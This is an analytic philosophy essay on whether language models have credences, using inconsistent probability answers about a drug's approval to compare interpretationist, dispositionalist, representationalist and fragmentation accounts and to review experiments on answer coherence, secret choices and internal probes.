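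Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. The violation rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because any deviation counted, however small, and the models sampled their answers with some randomness. Suppose a model has a single credence of 0.60 in an event, and each report is independently and equally likely to be right, 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. Its reports for the event and its negation would fail to sum to exactly 1 two thirds of the time, even though the model has one coherent belief. Random variation of this size can't explain a conflict as large as 35 versus 88 percent, but it could explain many of the smaller ones.

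Some of the questions also differed in meaning. In one pair, one question asked whether federal courts would "block" certain restrictions on mail-in ballots, and the other asked whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70 and 60 percent may have been coherent.

Coherence within a conversation is also ambiguous evidence of a belief. When Andrews and Sarkar put all their questions in one query, the earlier answers remained visible, so a model that had just given an event 0.35 could give its negation 0.65 by subtraction. To test whether a conversation has a belief of its own, an experimenter needs answers that share the conversation's history but cannot influence each other.

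### Branches of one conversation

Smolin and Wilder obtained such answers by copying a conversation partway through. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case, such as how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without asking for a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage, without showing the model its other answers. They did this for 30 cases in each of their three domains.

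A model's answers to the same case were more alike when they followed the same passage of reasoning than when they followed different passages. The choice of passage typically explained about half of the variance in a model's answers to a case. For example, if those answers had a standard deviation of 0.10, the averages for different passages would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and so would the answers after any one passage.

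Whether this variation is noise depends on which entity holds the belief. Suppose one passage about the drug focuses on side effects and leads to answers around 0.50, while another focuses on benefits and leads to answers around 0.70. If each conversation holds its own belief, averaging the two to 0.60 loses the difference between them. If the model holds a single belief across conversations, the answers are samples of that belief, and 0.60 is a better estimate of it than either answer alone.

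The choice of entity also affects how a user should collect answers. When half of the variance comes from the reasoning, averaging five answers that follow the same passage of reasoning leaves 60 percent of the variance around the model's overall average, while averaging one answer from each of five passages leaves 20 percent. A user who wants to know the belief held in one conversation should instead ask several times after the same passage.

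The experiment also provides some support for the view that all conversations share a belief. Answers in one branch still helped to predict answers in another, although facts in the case that any competent reader would notice may partly explain this. Similarly, the agreement within a branch may come from the reasoning text, which might lead a different model to the same number. Giving one model's reasoning to another and asking the second model for a probability would show how much of the belief is in the text and how much depends on the weights.

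### Keeping a secret choice

A conversation is a better candidate for holding a belief if it can retain something that nobody has written down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of twenty questions. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten named things, then answered another model's yes/no questions about it. After each turn, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that this exchange did not become part of the main conversation.

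The reported choice changed at least once in 94 to 100 percent of dialogues, depending on the model and the game. GPT-4o's choice changed in 43 percent of turns when it had picked a number and 23 percent when it had picked a named thing. A model acting as judge nevertheless found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers. Someone reading the dialogue would have thought GPT-4o had one item in mind throughout.

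Random sampling can't explain most of these changes, because the experimenters set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. The models probably never made a lasting choice, and picked an item that fit the conversation each time someone asked. The planned rhyme shows that an unwritten plan can guide the rest of a line, but a secret choice apparently doesn't last reliably from one turn to the next. Luo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, so newer models may do better.

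The result is less damaging for beliefs about evidence. The file on the drug stays in the conversation, so the model can work out much the same probability from it at every turn, whereas nothing in the text determines which of ten numbers a model picked. The study does undermine the assumption that a model must have had a particular number in mind before anyone asked for it.

### Whether personas could form a group with a view

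A model may be more like a group whose members are its personas than like a single believer. We commonly say that a court or a company believes something, even when its members disagree. List and Pettit, who proved the theorem about combining yes/no answers to linked questions, argue in *Group Agency* that a group is an agent in its own right if it represents how things are, has aims, and acts on its representations to pursue those aims. Its views have to be consistent enough to act on. Because majority voting on each question can't guarantee this, the group sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its members reject.

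Suppose three panel members, rather than three wordings, gave the three sets of yes/no answers about whether a drug is effective and safe. If the panel's rules require it to vote on each property and accept what follows from the votes, it declares the drug both effective and safe. Only one member agrees, but this is still the panel's view, because the panel recommends approval based on it and has to take it into account in later decisions. A journalist could poll the members and find that on average they give the drug a 0.40 chance of being both effective and safe. That average would not be the panel's view, because the panel never adopted it and doesn't act on it.

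A user who averages the answers of a model's personas is in the journalist's position. The average would be the model's own view only if the model arrived at that number through some process of its own, and its later answers and choices followed from it. Something like this can happen within a conversation, because the earlier answers remain in the text, like the minutes of a meeting. The two stronger models in Filbry and colleagues' experiment mostly kept their later answers consistent with their earlier ones. No such record carries over between conversations, so when the Assistant answers the question about non-approval, it has no access to the 0.60 it gave elsewhere.

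The comparison with a group also fails because a model's characters are unlike the members of a panel. People on a panel have opinions before they meet and can object to each other's arguments. The reviewer and the investor appear only when a user asks for them, in separate conversations, and both use the same weights. A user can also add a character with one sentence and so change the average, whereas a panel has a fixed list of members. Panel members accept that the panel's decisions bind them when they act on its behalf. Nothing similar commits the reviewer to the Assistant's 0.60, or either of them to the average of their two probabilities.

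A developer could supply part of what is missing by giving the system an explicit record of its beliefs that carries over from one conversation to the next, as Filbry and colleagues recommend for AI systems used in scientific research. If the system started every conversation about the drug from a stored probability, revised it when new evidence arrived, and used it to decide what to recommend, it would come much closer to List and Pettit's standard, even if the personas still disagreed. But the belief would belong to the whole system, including the record, and the same weights running without the record would not have it.

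## Whether inconsistency defeats belief ascription

If the Assistant is one believer across all its conversations, its 0.60 for approval conflicts with the 0.45 implied by its answer about non-approval. No single credence matches both answers. Whether the Assistant therefore has no credence in approval depends on what it means to have a belief, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Beliefs as the best explanation of behavior

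According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, contrast it with the idea that language models only transmit what people have written, as a photocopier does. It is hard to explain on that idea how models invent a new name and use it to refer to something, but easy if they have beliefs and intentions. Interpretationism does not require any particular state inside the system. Lederman and Mahowald stress that it does not require consciousness either, and that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs.

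An interpreter can tolerate limited inconsistency, because a few errors don't stop beliefs from explaining the rest of what someone does. But Davidson held, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, that isolated "beliefs" that fail to cohere with one another would not really be beliefs. Someone interpreting an unknown language should therefore start with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and assume that the speaker is mostly right about them. David Lewis was more forgiving, and thought we should even ascribe to speakers the errors we would have made with their evidence and training.

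Several hypotheses fit the two answers in the drug case. The model may have a credence of 0.525 and overstate every probability by 0.075, or it may have a credence of 0.60 and handle negation badly. It may also have no view and produce a plausible number each time someone asks. To choose among these, an interpreter would look at what else the model does. Suppose it advises an investor about the maker's shares and a patient about whether to wait for the drug, and all its advice suits someone who thinks approval is slightly more likely than not. A belief would then help explain why the advice fits together, which the last hypothesis leaves unexplained, and the mismatch between the two answers would be a minor error.

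The advice might make equally good sense whether the model's probability of approval is 0.525 or 0.60. An interpretationist could then say that the model believes approval is slightly more likely than not, but that there is no fact about the exact number.

This approach needs a strict standard for a good explanation because, as Wilder argues, sufficiently bizarre beliefs can explain any behavior. An ascribed belief has to predict new behavior better than simpler hypotheses do, such as the hypothesis that the model repeats the figure that usually follows such a question in its training text.

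### Belief as a set of tendencies

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies to speak, act and reason in certain ways. Eric Schwitzgebel points out that someone can have some of these tendencies and lack others, and calls this in-between belief. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, gives an example that fits this description. When asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, Lucille says she doesn't know, but when asked whether the name was Gretl, she says, "Yes, of course." A dispositionalist can describe both tendencies and deny that there is a further question about what she really believes.

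In-between belief is different from a credence near one half. If someone says their credence that a coin will land heads is 0.5 however the question is worded, and bets accordingly, they fully have that credence. The Assistant only partly has a credence of 0.60 in approval, because it gives that number when the user asks plainly but not when the user asks about non-approval.

Some experiments suggest that models often have only part of the usual pattern. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of profiles and say which attribute had mattered most. The models chose as if they had stable priorities but could only partly report them. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol and colleagues, 2026) describes models that defended key commitments in conversation but eventually abandoned them under pressure. Some recent models resisted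 better, but they also abandoned their commitments in the end.

If belief requires lasting tendencies, a commitment that disappears after enough objections is at best an in-between case. But people also lose confidence when others disagree with them, and this can be reasonable. The commitment most clearly falls short of belief when the objections contain no new evidence.

Schwitzgebel's own account also includes tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when the belief turns out to be false. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks whether AI systems can have beliefs and desires, questions whether belief requires such experiences. If belief does require them, even a perfectly coherent model might have no beliefs.

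Dispositionalism can accommodate the conflict in the drug case, but it gives the user no reason to pool the answers. The model tends to output 0.60 for one question and 0.55 for the other, and neither tendency is a disposition to treat approval as 52.5 percent likely.

### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists hold that believing something requires an internal representation of it that plays the right role. *AI Wellbeing* applies this view to language agents, which are programs that are built around a language model and store their beliefs and plans as English sentences. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an internal language, and language agents clearly do something similar in English.

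A language agent can have beliefs of this sort even when they are inconsistent. Suppose it records in one note that approval is 60 percent likely and in another that non-approval is 55 percent likely, and it consults one note when planning some tasks and the other when planning others. It then has two conflicting beliefs rather than none.

A language model without such notes would have to hold its beliefs in its activations, and, as with the hospital's records, finding information there is not enough to show that it has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues also require a belief to be the kind of state that is defective if it is false. Falsely believing that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is a mistake, for example, but imagining it is not. In their view, training a model only to predict text does not hold its internal states to this standard, because a false representation is not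 defective if it helps to predict the text. Later training that rewards truthfulness might do so, although they admit that human raters can reward only what the raters themselves believe to be true.

Representationalists also disagree about what role a belief has to play. According to *AI Wellbeing*, those who take the role from the science of human cognition may deny that language agents have beliefs, because the agents' internal workings are so different from ours, while those who take it from common sense would probably accept that they do. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of both internal representations and dispositions to act.

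### Four conditions for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein turn these ideas into four testable conditions. They think behavior is poor evidence of what a language model believes, partly because nobody can pay it for accurate forecasts. Researchers can, however, read and change its activations. The conditions apply to any internal representation that researchers find with a probe. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tests all four.

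| Condition | What it requires of the representation | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | It gives equivalent sentences the same value, covers combinations such as "A and B", and roughly obeys logic and probability | Moderate |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for different subjects | Consistent across subjects when the probe's training data were diverse |
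| Use | The model relies on it in deciding what to write | Changing the activations reliably changed behavior |

No single condition is enough to show that a probe has found a model's belief. A probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell separated true from false statements of common facts with over 80 percent accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probe had detected something that went with truth only in sentences like those it was trained on. Such a probe could produce inconsistent probabilities for a drug's approval and non-approval even if the model were coherent. Coherence alone is also not enough, because a probe could detect someone else's coherent opinion, such as the drug maker's.

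To test whether a model uses a representation of truth, researchers can alter the activations that seem to mark a claim as true so that they mark it as false. If the model then performs worse on tasks that depend on the claim, it was probably using the representation. This test is harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no fixed effect on what the model says, because an honest speaker and a deceiver would use the same belief differently.

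All four conditions are matters of degree, so a moderate level of coherence doesn't rule out belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people don't seem to be perfectly coherent either. They require coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. The answers in the drug case don't allow this on a question that matters, since one puts the probability of approval above 50% and the other puts it below.

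Researchers can't test the accuracy condition on the drug, because nobody knows yet whether regulators will approve it. They would have to check the probe on settled facts and rely on uniformity to apply it to the drug. The probe would also have to measure degrees of confidence, which a probe trained only to separate true statements from false ones may not do.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. Their results count against the claim that models are too inconsistent to believe anything, but moderate coherence does not show that any model has a precise credence. Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a more general objection in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that methods for reading beliefs from internal states are too fragile, and that researchers should base their interpretations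 on behavior. The condition of use, under which a representation is a belief only if it affects what the model does, partly answers this objection.

### Several bodies of belief in one agent

David Lewis once believed that the train tracks in Princeton ran north–south, that Nassau Street ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Egan imagines that if Lewis were asked which way was north, he would point along the tracks when on the train, and at right angles to the street when on Nassau Street. Wherever he was, he would say that the street and the tracks were parallel. Each response makes sense, but no consistent map of the town would explain all three.

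Egan explains such cases by fragmentation, the view that one person can have several bodies of belief that guide behavior in different situations. In another of his examples, a power cut turns off someone's television, so they go upstairs to check their email on a computer that also needs electricity. They knew the computer would not work but did not use this knowledge. If a single body of belief guided everything they did, we would have to say either that they did not know this or that their beliefs did not guide their trip upstairs. Allowing that body of belief to be inconsistent would not help, because all of it would still be available in every situation.

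A single body of belief can change between actions only in ways that new evidence or reasoning could explain. The model received no new evidence in the drug case.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo model fragmentation mathematically. As *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) describes their model, an agent has a separate probability function for each condition under which it makes a choice. The Assistant could have one function that gives approval 0.60 and non-approval 0.40, and another that gives them 0.45 and 0.55. Each function is coherent, and a bettor can profit only by trading on both. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, likewise argues that we can require consistency while denying that a person has one unified set of beliefs.

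In this model, an agent makes logical progress when it learns how sentences are logically related and updates all its probability functions accordingly. A language model with no memory between conversations can't do this by itself. If a user points out that two of its answers conflict, it may correct them in that conversation but give the same conflicting answers in the next.

If the Assistant is fragmented in this way, the model has credences about approval, but 0.525 is not one of them, because neither of the probability functions that guide its answers gives approval that probability.

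Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that such explanations are empty, because calling a fragment active only means that its beliefs are guiding behavior. The theory then predicts that people act on a belief in situations where they act on it. In the drug case, saying that the 0.45 fragment becomes active when the user asks about non-approval just repeats what we already knew. If researchers discovered which prompts lead to which numbers, they could predict the answers from that alone, and talk of fragments would add nothing.

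Norby also argues that fragmentation makes belief too easy to have. Suppose someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. They act as if the tooth were gold, but they don't believe it. If acting on a claim in some situations were enough for belief, the skeptical reviewer's 0.30 would also be one of the model's beliefs. Norby thinks a belief has to guide behavior across a wide range of situations.

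The objection that the theory is empty is convincing when the only evidence is two answers and the theory supplies one fragment for each. It would be less convincing if a few fragments accounted for many answers. For example, the fragment that assigns 0.45 might also predict what the model says about rejection, delays and losses, while the fragment that assigns 0.60 might predict what it says about launch dates and sales. Researchers could then test this grouping on new prompts. They would still need to distinguish belief from mere acceptance, for instance by checking whether the model keeps to each number when challenged.

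### The argument from incoherence to no credence

The general argument that language models have no credences because their answers break the laws of probability would also show that people have none. The people in Costello and Watts's experiment often broke the conjunction rule, yet hardly anyone would conclude that they had no opinions about the weather.

The argument makes a standard for good credences part of the definition of a credence. Hofweber and colleagues define credences without that standard, so a model can have credences in a proposition and its negation that don't sum to 1. Such a model is less rational, but it still has credences. They also distinguish irrational things, which fail to meet the norms of rationality, from arational things, such as toasters, to which those norms don't apply. Anyone who calls the Assistant's answers irrational is therefore already assuming that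 the Assistant has beliefs.

The Assistant's answers alone do not show whether it is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a typical assistant has learned both to predict contradictory text and to be truthful. When it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be truthful or correctly predicting contradictory text. This difficulty is smaller with people, because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Their solution is to train a new model on partly artificial text with a known amount of incoherence. In related experiments, the models' internal probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was.

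How incoherent a believer can be is a better question than whether any incoherence rules out belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the models it examined, but treats their incoherence as something to study rather than as a reason to stop attributing beliefs to them. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Mark Schervish and colleagues and by the philosopher Julia Staffel that makes degrees of coherence precise. Staffel also asks why someone who can't be perfectly coherent should try to be more coherent.

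One answer is that a model can do better or worse by the standards for credences without ever fully meeting them, as the drug case illustrates. Moving the probabilities for approval and non-approval halfway to the nearest coherent pair changes them from 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.5625 and 0.5125, which still sum to more than 1. Yet the total squared error falls from 0.463 to 0.454 if regulators approve the drug, and from 0.563 to 0.554 if they do not. Either way, the reduction is three quarters of what full coherence would achieve.

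Incoherence also limits how precisely a single set of credences can describe a model's answers. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment, a single distribution could describe GPT-OSS-120B's answers almost exactly, but for Mistral Small 3.2 the unavoidable error was large enough to turn a probability of 0.60 into 0.40. If a model is nearly certain of each of six incompatible answers, as Matta and colleagues' results suggest one was, every coherent set of credences differs from at least one of those answers by at least about 0.83. A single set is then almost useless for predicting what the model will answer. As incoherence increases, ascribing a credence becomes steadily less informative, with no obvious point at which it becomes false.

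### Whether credence ascriptions could be false anyway

Coherent answers would not prove that a model has the credences it states. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models mean this literally, as a claim about mental states that help cause behavior. All such claims are false if language models have no credences, and most could still be false if models have credences that the usual methods fail to measure.

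They find it plausible that language models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can use a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a claim is true. The activations therefore contain information about truth, but a model could carry such information without believing anything. For example, if the strength of a model's desires about various claims happened to correlate with truth, a probe could predict truth from those desires. Even a belief-like state might mark claims only as true or false, without any degree of confidence.

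This skepticism applies equally to a model that answers 0.60 for approval and 0.40 for non-approval. Its answers are coherent, but they may come from a tendency to make related numbers sum to 1.

The strength of the skeptical argument depends on the theory of belief. Keeling and Street set aside the view, common in economics, that credences are only a convenient way of summarizing consistent choices. That view leaves less room for error about a model's credences, and so does interpretationism. A user can misjudge a credence from one answer, but for an interpretationist, if a set of credences explains everything the model says and does better than any alternative, no hidden fact could make them all false. The argument is most serious for a representationalist whose only evidence is the model's answers, because very different internal states could produce the same answers.

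### What would make one pooled number correct

It would be the opposite mistake to infer that a model always has a credence because its answers can always be pooled. In the drug case, the plain average is 0.525, but other rules and weights give other numbers. We can calculate all of these numbers, so being able to calculate one isn't enough to make it the model's credence.

Keeling and Street consider combining a model's answers to equivalent questions. This would avoid relying on one arbitrary wording, but they think it would need a separate reason to expect the result to reflect the model's credence. The theories of belief suggest different reasons. For a representationalist, 0.525 is correct if an internal state represents that probability and guides both answers, and the two wordings distort it in opposite directions. Editing that state should then move both answers. For an interpretationist,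 0.525 is correct if attributing it to the model explains the rest of the model's behavior better than attributing 0.60, 0.45 or a pair of numbers. A dispositionalist would require the model to treat approval as about 52.5 percent likely in most situations, with the two original questions as exceptions.

Experimenters could look for such a pattern by asking the model to make decisions that depend on whether the drug is approved, without asking for the probability of approval. Suppose training a hospital's staff to use the drug will save the hospital $100,000 if regulators approve the drug and nothing if they don't. Someone who cares only about expected savings would recommend the training whenever it costs less than $100,000 times their credence in approval. The experimenters could vary the cost across separate conversations to find where the model's recommendation changes. To separate belief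 from readiness to act, they would also need decisions that pay off if regulators don't approve the drug, such as renewing a contract for an older treatment.

If the recommendations changed at costs near $52,500 for the training, and near $47,500 for a contract that saves $100,000 if the drug isn't approved, 0.525 would describe something that guides the model's behavior. If they changed at $60,000 and $55,000, the model would be acting on the two numbers it states. Fragmentation or a general bias toward whatever outcome the question mentions could explain this, and the experimenters would need to test more of the model's decisions to tell which. If the thresholds moved whenever an irrelevant detail changed, such as the name of the hospital, no single number would explain the recommendations, and 0.525 would be only the average of two answers.
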